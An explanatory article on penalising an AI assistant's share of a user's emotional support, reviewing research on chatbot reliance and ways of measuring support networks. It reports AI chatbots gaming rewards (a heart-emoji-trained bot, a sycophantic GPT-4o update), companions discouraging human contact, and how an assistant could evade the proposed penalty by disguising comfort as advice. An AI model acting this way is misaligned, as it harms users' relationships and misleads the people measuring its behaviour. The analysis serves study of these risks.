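# Penalizing an AI assistant's share of a user's social support network

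## What would it mean to penalize an assistant's share of someone's support?

An AI assistant's share of a person's emotional support is the fraction of their comfort, listening, reassurance and understanding that comes from the assistant rather than from other people. A developer could train an assistant with a penalty that increases with this fraction. The worry is that a chatbot may become the main or only place some users take their troubles.

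An assistant's share of a user's emotional support can be written as S = A / (A + H), where A is the amount of support the user gets from the assistant in a given period and H is the amount they get from other people in that period. For example, a hypothetical user, Maya, seeks comfort 40 times in a month, 16 times from the assistant and 24 times from people, mostly her sister and a friend from work. The assistant's share is 16/40, or 40%. Another hypothetical user, Dan, seeks comfort 20 times that month, always from the assistant, so its share is 100%. Counting occasions keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is a crude measure because it gives a two-minute exchange the same weight as an evening with a sister.

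### Support and reliance

The University of Pennsylvania's *Social Support*, a web page on measuring support in health research, lists emotional, informational and instrumental support as the kinds that studies most often measure. Emotional support is comfort, listening, reassurance and understanding given to someone who is troubled. Informational support is facts and advice, and instrumental support is practical help. If Maya's father goes into the hospital, the friend who sits up with her gives emotional support, the nurse who explains the operation gives informational support, and the neighbor who feeds the cat gives instrumental support. Only the friend's support would count toward S.

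Kinds of support are hard to separate when they come from a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people commonly get comfort from general-purpose assistants by accident, while using them for something else. A worker asks for help with a tense email, starts complaining about the colleague, and gets sympathy along with the edits. Several of Maya's 16 occasions may have begun this way, and whoever computes A has to decide whether to count them.

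A second distinction is between received support, the supportive acts that took place, and perceived support, a person's belief that support would be there if needed. The counts for Maya and Dan measure received support. Dan got none from people that month, so S is 100% whether he is quite sure that his brother would drop everything if he rang or isn't sure that anyone would.

A designer presumably cares about reliance rather than either of these. Reliance includes both how readily a person turns to the assistant for support and how badly they would cope without it. One can be high while the other is low. For example, someone might open the app every night because it is already on their phone, but not mind if it disappeared.

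Reliance is also weaker than attachment or addiction, though writers on chatbots often use the words interchangeably. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies, conducted by the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. In the classic theory, attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffering when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. Because their set was small and not exhaustive, this finding is about how thin the evidence is. Still, Dan can rely on a chatbot for reassurance twenty times a month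 without meeting either description, so a high S is not enough to diagnose attachment or addiction.

### How common emotional use is

Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May 2026 survey for Elon University, classed 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". This group includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use AI for support. In the illustrated report on the same survey, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 66% of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, 32% to discuss their feelings or things on their mind, and 20% when they felt lonely. The last two shares are about 9% and 5% of internet-using adults. On a differently worded question, half of the companion users agreed that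 they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which would be 13% or 14% of internet-using adults.

So people like Maya are a sizable minority, but people like Dan are harder to count. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 24% of the companion users would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 36% would not miss it at all, and 11% would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family. These answers are closer to a measure of reliance than any usage figure, but they don't show how many people are like Dan, because someone with plenty of people around them can also miss a chatbot.

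Rainie and Husser asked the companion users how many different chatbots or personalities they use regularly, and 53% answered one, 31% two, and 16% three or more. The formula for S counts only one assistant and people, so it leaves out the other chatbots or personalities that nearly half of these users have. Suppose Maya starts taking 6 of her 16 troubles to a rival company's chatbot. The first company now counts 10 occasions against her 24 with people, and its share drops from 40% to about 29%, although she confides in machines as much as before.

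### Rewards, penalties and proxies

Developers shape an assistant's manner largely through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and update it so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating serves as the reward. Over many thousands of rounds, the assistant moves toward whatever raises the reward, whether or not the reward measures what the developers intended. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward. If a reply gains points for being helpful and loses some because the assistant's share of the user's support is high, training favors replies with a high total.

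Designers can rarely measure what they care about, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, wanted people to be satisfied with Meta's chatbot, and used the heart emoji that users put on roughly one message in a thousand as their proxy. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a separate model to predict hearts, then rewarded the chatbot for predicted hearts as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts drew 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores slipped. Training that was pushed too far also produced a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends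 warmly. Improving the proxy without improving what it stands for is called gaming the measure, or reward hacking.

Hearts measure approval, and training for approval can affect how an assistant gives comfort. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it so eager to please that it validated doubts and fueled anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had probably made the problem worse in combination with other changes. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for developers to optimize language models for well-being, argues more generally that training on people's preferences reinforces what feels supportive in the moment, and that companies' retention goals have the same effect.

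That argument concerns only the next reply, but approval creates a further incentive over a long relationship. Say Maya has quarreled with her sister. The assistant could comfort her and suggest calling her sister tomorrow, or comfort her and add that it is always there and understands her in a way her family may not. She might rate the two replies about equally tonight. But the second makes her more likely to bring her next problem to the assistant, which gives it another chance to earn a rating from someone already inclined to give a good one. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this mathematically with an adviser that earns approval every round. Building reliance lowers approval slightly at first but raises it later, so it becomes the best strategy once the relationship is long enough. In one worked example, with numbers chosen for illustration,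 the threshold was 16 rounds. The model does not show how often real assistants follow this incentive.

Users of AI companions interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described chatbots that presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood. When one participant's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfillment was to her. Participants thought such exchanges made them more likely to rely on the AI relationship. The behavior seems uncommon in the wider population, though users may not always notice it. In the Elon survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 6% of companion users said their bot at times discourages them from talking with other people.

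### Why the share and not the total

A designer who wanted to remove this incentive could penalize only A, the total amount of support the assistant gives. This would be much simpler, since the company can count A from its own records. But Maya, with an A of 16, and Dan, with an A of 20, would then look almost the same. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of chatbot use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person manages their emotions.

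Penalizing the share also makes more sense when someone needs more support. If Maya has a terrible month and seeks comfort twice as often from everyone, 32 times from the assistant and 48 times from people, a penalty on the total doubles just when she needs the help, while her S stays at 40%.

Probably the best reason to prefer the share is that it also falls when the person gets more support from others, whereas a penalty on the total falls only if the assistant gives less. If the assistant helps Maya reconcile with her sister, and Maya then turns to people 32 times instead of 24, the share falls from 40% to 33% even though the assistant withheld nothing. This fits a principle that *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes for companion apps, that they should complement human relationships and not replace them.

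Dan's share is harder to lower. With H at zero, S is 100% whether he turns to the assistant twenty times or once, so comforting him less doesn't reduce S unless he gives up on the assistant altogether. Otherwise, S falls only if a person supports him, and Dan may have no such person. The case for the penalty also assumes that the assistant's support tends to replace human support, an empirical claim that may be true of some users and false of others.

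### A proposal made of existing parts

As of December 2026, no published system appears to train an assistant on its share of a person's support. Some recent methods for training comforting chatbots reward only the comfort. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user has an emotion score that changes during the conversation, and the final score is the reward. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a reward for empathy with a reward for a captivating, human-like style. Neither method includes a reward term for whom else the user talks to.

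Researchers could build the proposed share penalty from parts already developed for other purposes. The nearest published objective is in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026), which aims for "support without dependency" by weighing supportiveness and support for the user's autonomy against the risks of dependency and coercion. The penalty itself could be modeled on *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026), which proposes subtracting from the helpfulness reward whenever a reply mirrors the user's emotion beyond a set threshold.

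Other work offers ways to test the result. *CoMPASS* (2026) scripts a simulated user who grows dependent in stages, first asking the chatbot what to do about small matters and eventually expressing reluctance to seek help elsewhere. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes an automated grader for conversations in which the user shows loneliness, dependence on the AI or trouble with other people. The grader flags an assistant that presents itself as a replacement for human connection or approves of the user's withdrawal, unless the user asked for a companion or best-friend roleplay. Because it grades what the assistant wrote, it would give Maya and Dan the same verdict if their conversations were identical, whether the assistant's share of their support was 40% or 100%.

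A developer can compute each of these quantities from the text of a conversation, real or simulated. It can't compute S this way, because the conversations counted in H happen elsewhere. It knows only what Maya happens to mention about her 24 talks with her sister and her friend, so it would have to guess H, and the assistant's share of her support depends heavily on that guess. The share is 67% if H is 8 and 25% if H is 48. With Dan, the developer can't easily tell whether he has no one or just never mentions his friends. To learn more, it would have to ask users about their private lives or watch them, so a tool meant to protect people's relationships would collect data on those relationships.

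The other difficulty is that S, once it enters the reward, is a proxy like the hearts, and training will favor whatever lowers it. The assistant could lower it slowly by helping Maya turn to her sister again, or more quickly by phrasing comfort as advice, so that the software counting emotional support misses it. If half of her 16 occasions drop out of the count this way, the measured share falls from 40% to 25%, even though Maya turns to the assistant as often as before.

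## Does support from an AI replace support from people?

Dan took all 20 of his troubles to the assistant, which could have come about in two ways. Perhaps his brother used to call every Sunday, but the calls petered out after Dan found it easier to type. This is displacement, where using the assistant reduces human support. Or perhaps Dan moved to a city where he knew nobody and opened the chatbot because he had no one to call. This is compensation, where someone uses the assistant because they already lack human support. S is 100% in both cases, but an assistant that held back might return Dan to his brother in the first case and would leave him with nobody in the second.

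For Maya, replacement is a matter of degree. Of the 16 troubles she took to the assistant, she would have taken some fraction r to her sister or her friend if the assistant had not existed. Her human support would then have been H = 24 + 16r occasions, which is 40 if r is 1 (complete displacement), 24 if r is 0 (pure compensation), and 28 if r is a quarter. Her actual month is the same in every case, so r can't be determined from S.

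Following people over time helps somewhat to distinguish displacement from compensation. If Maya starts calling her sister less after she takes up the assistant, displacement is more likely, and if the calls had already become less frequent, compensation is. But a third factor can cause both changes. Someone sliding into depression may stop seeing friends in March and discover a chatbot in April without either causing the other. Randomized experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use an AI or not, then comparing how much human contact the two groups have. If AI use displaces human contact, the group without AI should have more of it. If people use AI only to fill a gap, taking it away should leave human contact unchanged. Both processes can also occur in the same person, each reinforcing the other.

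### Whom people choose next

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether a single conversation can change whom people would turn to next. They recruited 1,951 people for three studies. The first surveyed 250 people about their beliefs and choices, and the other two added a live conversation. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of this preference, told them whether it was an AI or a person, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were fellow participants with the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. After excluding the listeners and failed conversations,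 the researchers had 944 people to compare.

Most participants asked for the AI, from 63% to 76% depending on the study. On average, they expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental, and both beliefs predicted the choice. After the chat, the researchers asked participants whether they would want an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had just talked to the AI, 70.1% picked an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

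The two groups already differed before the conversations, so that result may overstate the pull toward AI. Based on the number of people in each combination of choice and partner, about 68% of those who got an AI had asked for one, compared with about 62% of those who got a human. The preference for AI barely changed among people who talked to one, and dropped by about 17 percentage points among people who talked to a stranger. This comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly in between. Still, most of the gap seems to come from people who wanted an AI, got a human, and minded it less than they expected. Participants who talked to a person rated human listeners 1.2 points less judgmental afterward, on a seven-point scale.

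Participants who had asked for a human but got the AI were also more likely to choose AI next time than those who asked for a human and got one. They rated the conversation no more empathetic or enjoyable than other participants rated a chat with a person, though they were somewhat more satisfied with it. Only participants who had wanted the AI rated it clearly above a human, and an automated grader found its replies equally empathetic toward both groups. But after talking to the AI, the participants who had wanted a human thought much better of AI as a source of support than they had before.

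This matters for the second Dan, the one in the new city. He wants to talk to a person but settles for a chatbot, which is compensation. The experience may make him more willing to choose the chatbot once a person is available, so compensation could become displacement without Dan deciding to drop anyone.

It is unclear how far the lab results apply to Dan's brother or Maya's sister. The human option was a stranger who typed about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. A sister who already knows about their father's illness offers a different kind of support, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose differently between an AI and a friend.

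### A month of daily conversation

To look at change over a longer period, Shi and colleagues used a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. Over the month, the proportion choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the proportion choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because participants could choose both.

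Nearly all of the change came from the people who had personal topics or a free choice:

| Topic | Chose AI: day 1 | Chose AI: day 28 | Chose a human: day 1 | Chose a human: day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everybody in the trial used ChatGPT, so the non-personal group serves as the comparison. After a month of impersonal conversations, that group's preference for confiding in AI had not risen. The open-ended group comes closest to ordinary use, and emotional support made up only 9.6% of its conversations, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Yet the open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's. Its preference for people fell by less, and that fall was not reliably larger than the one in the non-personal group.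 Perhaps a little emotional support among other conversations is enough to make someone more willing to confide in an AI, but it takes more to make them less willing to confide in people.

The researchers also found that the more often the AI's messages expressed empathy, the less likely the user was to choose a human at the end. The odds fell by nearly half with each additional standard deviation of empathy. The researchers didn't randomize the amount of empathy, though, and people with more to be upset about presumably prompted more of it. If the link is causal, it is a problem for anyone designing a penalty, because the empathy that makes comfort worth having would also draw people away from each other.

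All of these figures measure stated preferences, which can differ from the support people receive. Maya could leave "chatbot" blank on day 1 and tick it on day 28, yet still have her 24 talks with her sister and her friend that month. Someone else could keep ticking "human" on principle without calling anyone. A stated preference is closer to how readily a person turns to the assistant, which is one part of reliance, than to A or H.

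Shi and colleagues build a larger argument on the trial in their earlier essay on stumbling into AI support. They call the choice of confidant path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices steer later ones. After getting unplanned comfort from an AI, a user comes to think of AI as good at comforting and goes back to it with the next problem. Something similar happens between people when a colleague who responds warmly once becomes a regular confidant and crowds out others. They expect the pull to be stronger with AI because it is available at any hour and is never tired or distracted. Support from people, who have bad days and make demands, then starts to feel like more work, and they argue that the user eventually invests less in other people.

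The early steps of this argument have experimental support. The last step, from preferring AI to getting less support from people, does not, because neither the lab studies nor the 28-day results on preference tracked what participants did afterwards. If choices are path-dependent, choosing to talk to a person should also make that choice more likely next time. In the lab, five minutes with a stranger who wasn't very talkative shifted preferences more than five minutes with a chatbot did. So an assistant that got Maya to ring her sister once might be starting a habit.

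### Time with people

The most direct way to test for displacement is to give people a chatbot and measure whether their relationships change. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either text with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day for 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. However, ten minutes a day leaves most of people's time for others unchanged, and a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

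Heavier use might have a larger effect. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in the 28-day trial, the effect of talking to ChatGPT by voice on emotional well-being depended partly on participants' emotional state at the start and on how long they used it in total. But participants chose how long to continue beyond the daily five minutes, so some may have talked longer because they were unhappy. Phang and colleagues also analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. A trial that recruits ordinary users will include many people like Maya and may include hardly any like Dan, so its average result is weak evidence about him.

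Experiments that take AI away from people have given clearer results than those that add it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices. The same design could be used to audit an assistant already in use.

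Compared with the one-day group, people who went two weeks without AI became less lonely and reported more social support, each by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also reported more frequent in-person interactions, by almost a fifth of a standard deviation, and in daily surveys they reported interacting with more people. The difference in time spent socializing was not statistically significant across the whole period, but it grew from day to day. Time spent working, emotional state and general well-being didn't change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely.

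These effects are small, and there are reasons to be cautious about them. Participants knew what they had given up, and they reported on their own social lives. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, although an analysis that corrected for dropout gave similar estimates. Nearly a fifth of the fourteen-day finishers had used AI during the ban. Everyone in the study had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would find it hardest.

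Even so, this is the best evidence so far that AI use lowers human contact, and participants used AI mostly for practical purposes. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent purpose. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the collected conversations, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. When the fourteen-day group described how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, and about 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About as many reported little or no change as reported an improvement.

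Suppose Maya used to ring her sister to ask how long to roast a chicken, and the call would drift to their father. If she asks the assistant instead, she loses the rest of the call too. If 6 of her 24 talks with people began like this and no longer happen, H falls to 18 and S rises from 40% to 47%, although she has confided nothing more to the assistant. A penalty on S would then push the assistant to comfort her less, even though its cooking advice caused the rise.

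The penalty would have no effect with purely practical users. Someone who asks an assistant only for recipes and spreadsheet formulas has an A of zero, so his S is 0% as long as he has any human support, even if he has stopped calling most of his friends. Zhao and colleagues measured social contact and general social support rather than occasions of comfort, so it is hard to say how much emotional support people lose this way. But a penalty that counts only emotional support can't detect that loss in people who use AI only for practical tasks.

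Removing AI had an effect when adding a companion chatbot did not, which is a little odd. This may be because displacement builds up slowly. Zhao and colleagues found larger drops in loneliness among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but no link with how many minutes a day they used it. Someone who has spent two years asking an assistant things they once asked colleagues has more contact to recover than a newcomer could lose in three weeks. The two experiments also changed different things, since ten minutes of companionship a day replaces far less than an assistant that someone uses for everything.

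### Which comes first

The evidence for compensation comes from following people over time. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and tested whether chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use. The answer depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

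In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn describes the path from loneliness to chatbot use as intuitive and the path from chatbot use back to loneliness as more surprising. The evidence for the second path is also weaker, since the effect appears only on the single question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. Their data do suggest that a high share is often a symptom of low H, although feeling connected isn't the same as H, since people who see others often can still be lonely.

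Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied a group more like Dan: users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented personas. They surveyed 1,182 users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or disclosed more to them spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The correlations with in-person time were modest, between 0.14 and 0.17 in standardized terms. Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence of displacement.

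The finding fits compensation just as well. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen since the first. A user who had always spent an hour a day with other people would give the same answer as one who used to spend three hours and now spends one. Heavy chatbot use at the start also didn't directly predict lower well-being a year later, after the researchers accounted for how people felt at the start and how much they were using chatbots by the end. The link was indirect, through continued use, and people may well continue because they are still short of company.

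Dropout is another problem. Nearly two thirds of the original sample did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Those who returned had started with less intensive use and lower well-being than those who didn't. A statistical correction can adjust for differences like these, but not for anything the first survey didn't measure. Another 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. The study does show fairly well that use patterns persist, since intensive use at the start predicted more companionship use and more self-disclosure a year later. This fits the path-dependence argument, but people with a lasting need would show the same pattern.

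Smaller observational studies also have mixed results. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by AI at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations later, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Comfort from a machine could plausibly displace human support by making people more nervous of each other, although the researchers caution that their design can't prove such a mechanism. Studies of people with few human ties also conflict. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* links such use to lower loneliness among older adults in Guangzhou, most strongly among those with the fewest connections. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for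 Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), however, reports lower well-being among users with small networks who sought emotional support from AI companions.

### What a person loses in the exchange

Displacement would matter less if comfort from an AI helped as much as the comfort it replaced. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over two weeks with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, the students either texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, chatted with a bot called Sam, or wrote a brief journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to offer consistent support based on principles from relationship science.

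Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), published by the University of British Columbia, where the study's lead author works. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who talked to the chatbot, Sam, did no better than those who kept a journal.

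This trial compared how each kind of contact affected loneliness, so it doesn't test whether one displaces the other. It is still relevant to the share, which only counts occasions of support. If Maya's talks with the assistant do less for her loneliness than her talks with people, the share understates the loss each time one replaces a talk with her sister. New students are unusual, though, because they have just left most of their friends behind, and a fellow first-year can become a friend in a way that Sam can't. People also seek comfort for reasons other than loneliness. Someone who needs to calm down at 3 a.m. before an exam may be able to do so with a chatbot's help and still be just as lonely a fortnight later.

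### How much would come back?

A and H seem to affect each other, though the evidence is of uneven quality. Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI use reduces contact with people, but much of that effect probably comes from recipes and work questions, which don't count toward A. Folk and Dunn's observational data suggest that weak connection leads people to seek company from chatbots. Personal conversations with an AI also make people readier to choose one again, so a high A may help keep itself high. No experiment has yet changed how much emotional support people get from an AI and then measured how much they get from other people. Such an experiment would be needed to estimate r, the fraction of Maya's 16 occasions that would otherwise have gone to her sister and her friend.

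A lower share is hard to interpret without knowing r. Suppose a penalty leads the assistant to comfort Maya 8 times a month instead of 16. If r is 1, people provide all 8 of the lost occasions, so H rises to 32 and S falls to 20%. If r is 0, people provide none of them, so H stays at 24 and S falls to 25%. A developer watching the share would see similar success in both cases, but in the second Maya is comforted 32 times a month instead of 40. The outcome may also be worse than we would expect from r, because a sister who has got used to not hearing from Maya may be harder to talk to than before.

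The same cut would be more revealing with Dan, because his share, S, falls only if a person steps in. It drops to 50% if his brother takes up 10 of the 20 occasions.

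## How do researchers map who supports whom?

The calculations so far depend on knowing how often people comforted Maya. To find out, researchers have to ask her, and psychologists and sociologists do this in several ways. They may count the people she turns to, rate how close or available those people are, or count the times she got comfort. For the same month of Maya's life, the assistant's share of her support ranges from 8% to 60% depending on the method.

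Researchers designed nearly all of these methods for human relationships. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) observes that most work on chatbots and coping looks only at the user and the chatbot, with less attention to how AI support fits among the user's existing relationships. Anyone who wants to compute S therefore has to adapt the older methods.

### Lists of names

The simplest tool is the name generator, a survey question that asks someone to list the people who fill a given role. A well-known example is the *numgiven* question in the General Social Survey, which has run in the United States since 1972. Interviewers ask people to look back over six months and answer, "who are the people with whom you discussed matters important to you?" They prompt anyone who gives fewer than five names for more, and write down only the first five.

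People asked whom they discuss "important matters" with could name someone they talk to about a mortgage. Wang, Young and Miller (2021), in *The Structure of Social Support in Confidant Networks*, focused more on emotional support by asking 1,002 adults whom they talked to about interpersonal problems, such as upsetting co-workers or relationship trouble. Participants could name up to six people from the past three months. They gave each confidant's gender and relationship to them, and said which confidants knew each other.

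Suppose Maya answers this question by naming her sister, her friend from work, her father, a cousin, an old roommate and the assistant. The assistant is one of six confidants, so its share is 17%. However, she has to mention the assistant unprompted, because the question asks for people.

The limit on names can change the assistant's measured share. Suppose Maya names five people and the assistant, but the General Social Survey's interviewer records only the first five names. The assistant's share is 0% if she mentions it last and 20% if she mentions it earlier, but never the 17% it would be if all six names counted. Wang and colleagues describe five or six names as a compromise, since longer lists include people who aren't confidants and shorter ones leave out some who are.

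The share also depends on which network the researcher measures. *Contributions of the General Social Survey to Egocentric Network Research* (Marsden, Fekete and Baum, 2019) describes networks ranging from everyone a person knows to a small core who give major help or emotional support in hard times. It reports that the typical American has about 550 acquaintances, 17 trusted people and 4 or 5 good friends. An assistant added to each group would make up 0.2% of the acquaintances, 6% of the trusted people, and 17% to 20% of the good friends. The number of friends also depends on how the question is asked. When interviewers asked separately about close friends at work, in the neighborhood and elsewhere, the median total was 8, which would reduce the assistant's share to 11%. The small core is the relevant network for emotional support, since hardly anyone confides in all their acquaintances.

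Follow-up questions can narrow a list to the people who give comfort. In *Mapping support systems*, Vicary, Kapadia and colleagues (2025) asked 287 UK undergraduates for the initials of up to 15 people they would go to during a stressful time. For each person, the students gave the type of relationship, its length, and which of six kinds of support the person provided, such as emotional, financial or informational. If Maya's cousin lends her money but never comforts her, a researcher can drop the cousin from the list, which leaves the assistant as one of five emotional supporters, or 20%.

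People also confide some things far more selectively than others. For *Social relationships, mental health, and stigma*, Obatsa, Mburia-Mwalili and colleagues (2026) interviewed 61 people in western Kenya who had recently learned they had HIV. Each participant named ten people they had been in touch with in the past three months, and had told an average of 3.9 of them about the diagnosis. A chatbot added to such a list would be one of 11 contacts, or 9%. If the person had also told the chatbot, it would be one of about five who knew, or 20%. A general question about contacts can therefore understate an assistant's share of support for the troubles people find hardest to mention.

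All these counts give every name equal weight. Maya's sister comforted her a dozen times this month and her old roommate did so once, but each counts as one name.

### A grid of people and kinds of support

The social work researchers Elizabeth Tracy and James Whittaker developed the social network map, in which a caseworker asks someone to list the members of their network in eight areas of life, such as household, extended family, friends, neighbors and professional helpers. The person then rates how often each member is available to give emotional, informational and concrete (practical) support, choosing "hardly ever", "sometimes" or "almost always" for each kind. They also report how close they are to each member, how critical the member is of them, how often they are in contact, how long they have known each other, and whether help flows mainly one way.

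To calculate the assistant's share from the emotional column, a researcher could give 0 points for "hardly ever", 1 for "sometimes" and 2 for "almost always". Suppose Maya rates her sister, her friend and the assistant "almost always", her father and her roommate "sometimes", and her cousin "hardly ever". The total is 8 points, and the assistant's 2 points give it a share of 25%. The points are arbitrary, since the map doesn't establish that "almost always" is worth twice as much as "sometimes". If "almost always" were worth 3 points, the assistant's share would be 27%.

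*Support Networks of Primary Caregivers Receiving Family Preservation Services* (Tracy, Whittaker and colleagues, 1994) reports results from the map for 40 families whose children were at imminent risk of going into care. The main caregivers, mostly mothers, listed 502 network members, an average of 12.5 each. Of these members, 44 (8.8%) were professionals such as social workers.

These professionals are probably the closest thing on the maps to an AI assistant. Most had been in the caregiver's life for less than a year. Caregivers rated 81% of them hardly ever critical, compared with 63% of all network members, and half of them gave help without getting any in return. Their share depends heavily on what one counts:

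| What is counted | Professionals | Whole network | Professionals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network members | 44 | 502 | 8.8% |
| Members almost always available for emotional support | 27 | 275 | 10% |
| Members who mainly gave help | 22 | 69 | 32% |

Professionals made up less than a tenth of the network but almost a third (32%) of those who mainly gave help. Household members were about a fifth of the network but only 4 of the 69 who mainly gave, perhaps because many of them were children. The 32% doesn't measure the professionals' share of support, because caregivers described 314 relationships as give-and-take, and the friends and relatives in those relationships may have given a great deal while also receiving it. The question about who helps whom also covered every kind of help, so a lift to the clinic counted along with comfort.

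The overall figure of 8.8% also hides differences between families. Seventeen of the 40 caregivers named no professionals, so the 44 professionals belonged to the other 23 networks. If those networks were of average size, professionals made up about 15% of their members. A single average S for all of a developer's users could hide users like Dan in the same way, so the penalty would need a share for each user.

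One mother's map showed five friends, but closer examination found that they gave her little or no support. If she had also used a chatbot, counting names would have given it the same share as if all five were devoted friends. The maps also helped caseworkers point parents to possible support. One father, who was looking after his child alone while his partner was in drug treatment, was not turning to the people he knew for help. His caseworker circled the names of those who might help and left the map by his phone. If Maya filled in a map so that someone could estimate H, the exercise might remind her to call her cousin and so raise H.

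### Circles of closeness

In 1980 Robert Kahn and Toni Antonucci proposed the convoy model, in which each person moves through life with a group of others who protect and shape them. Antonucci later turned it into a drawing exercise. As *Measuring social relations* (Ajrouch, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the person starts with three concentric circles around the word "you". In the inner circle they write the names of people "so close that it's hard to imagine life without them". The middle circle is for people who are less close but still very important, and the outer circle is for anyone else important enough to include. Researchers then ask about each member's age, relationship, distance and frequency of contact, often stopping at ten members to save time.

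A simple count again makes the assistant one of six, or 17%. A researcher could instead give 3 points to each member in the inner circle, 2 to each in the middle and 1 to each in the outer. Maya puts her sister and father in the inner circle, her friend and roommate in the middle, and her cousin and the assistant in the outer one. The assistant then has 1 point out of 12, or 8%.

That is a third of its share on the grid, because closeness is not the same as comfort. Maya's father means far more to her than the assistant does, but he may not be able to comfort her much while he is ill, so weighting by closeness would be a poor way to estimate S. Still, the wording for the inner circle resembles one part of reliance, which is how badly someone would cope without the assistant. A user putting an assistant there would be a warning sign even if they seldom sought comfort from it.

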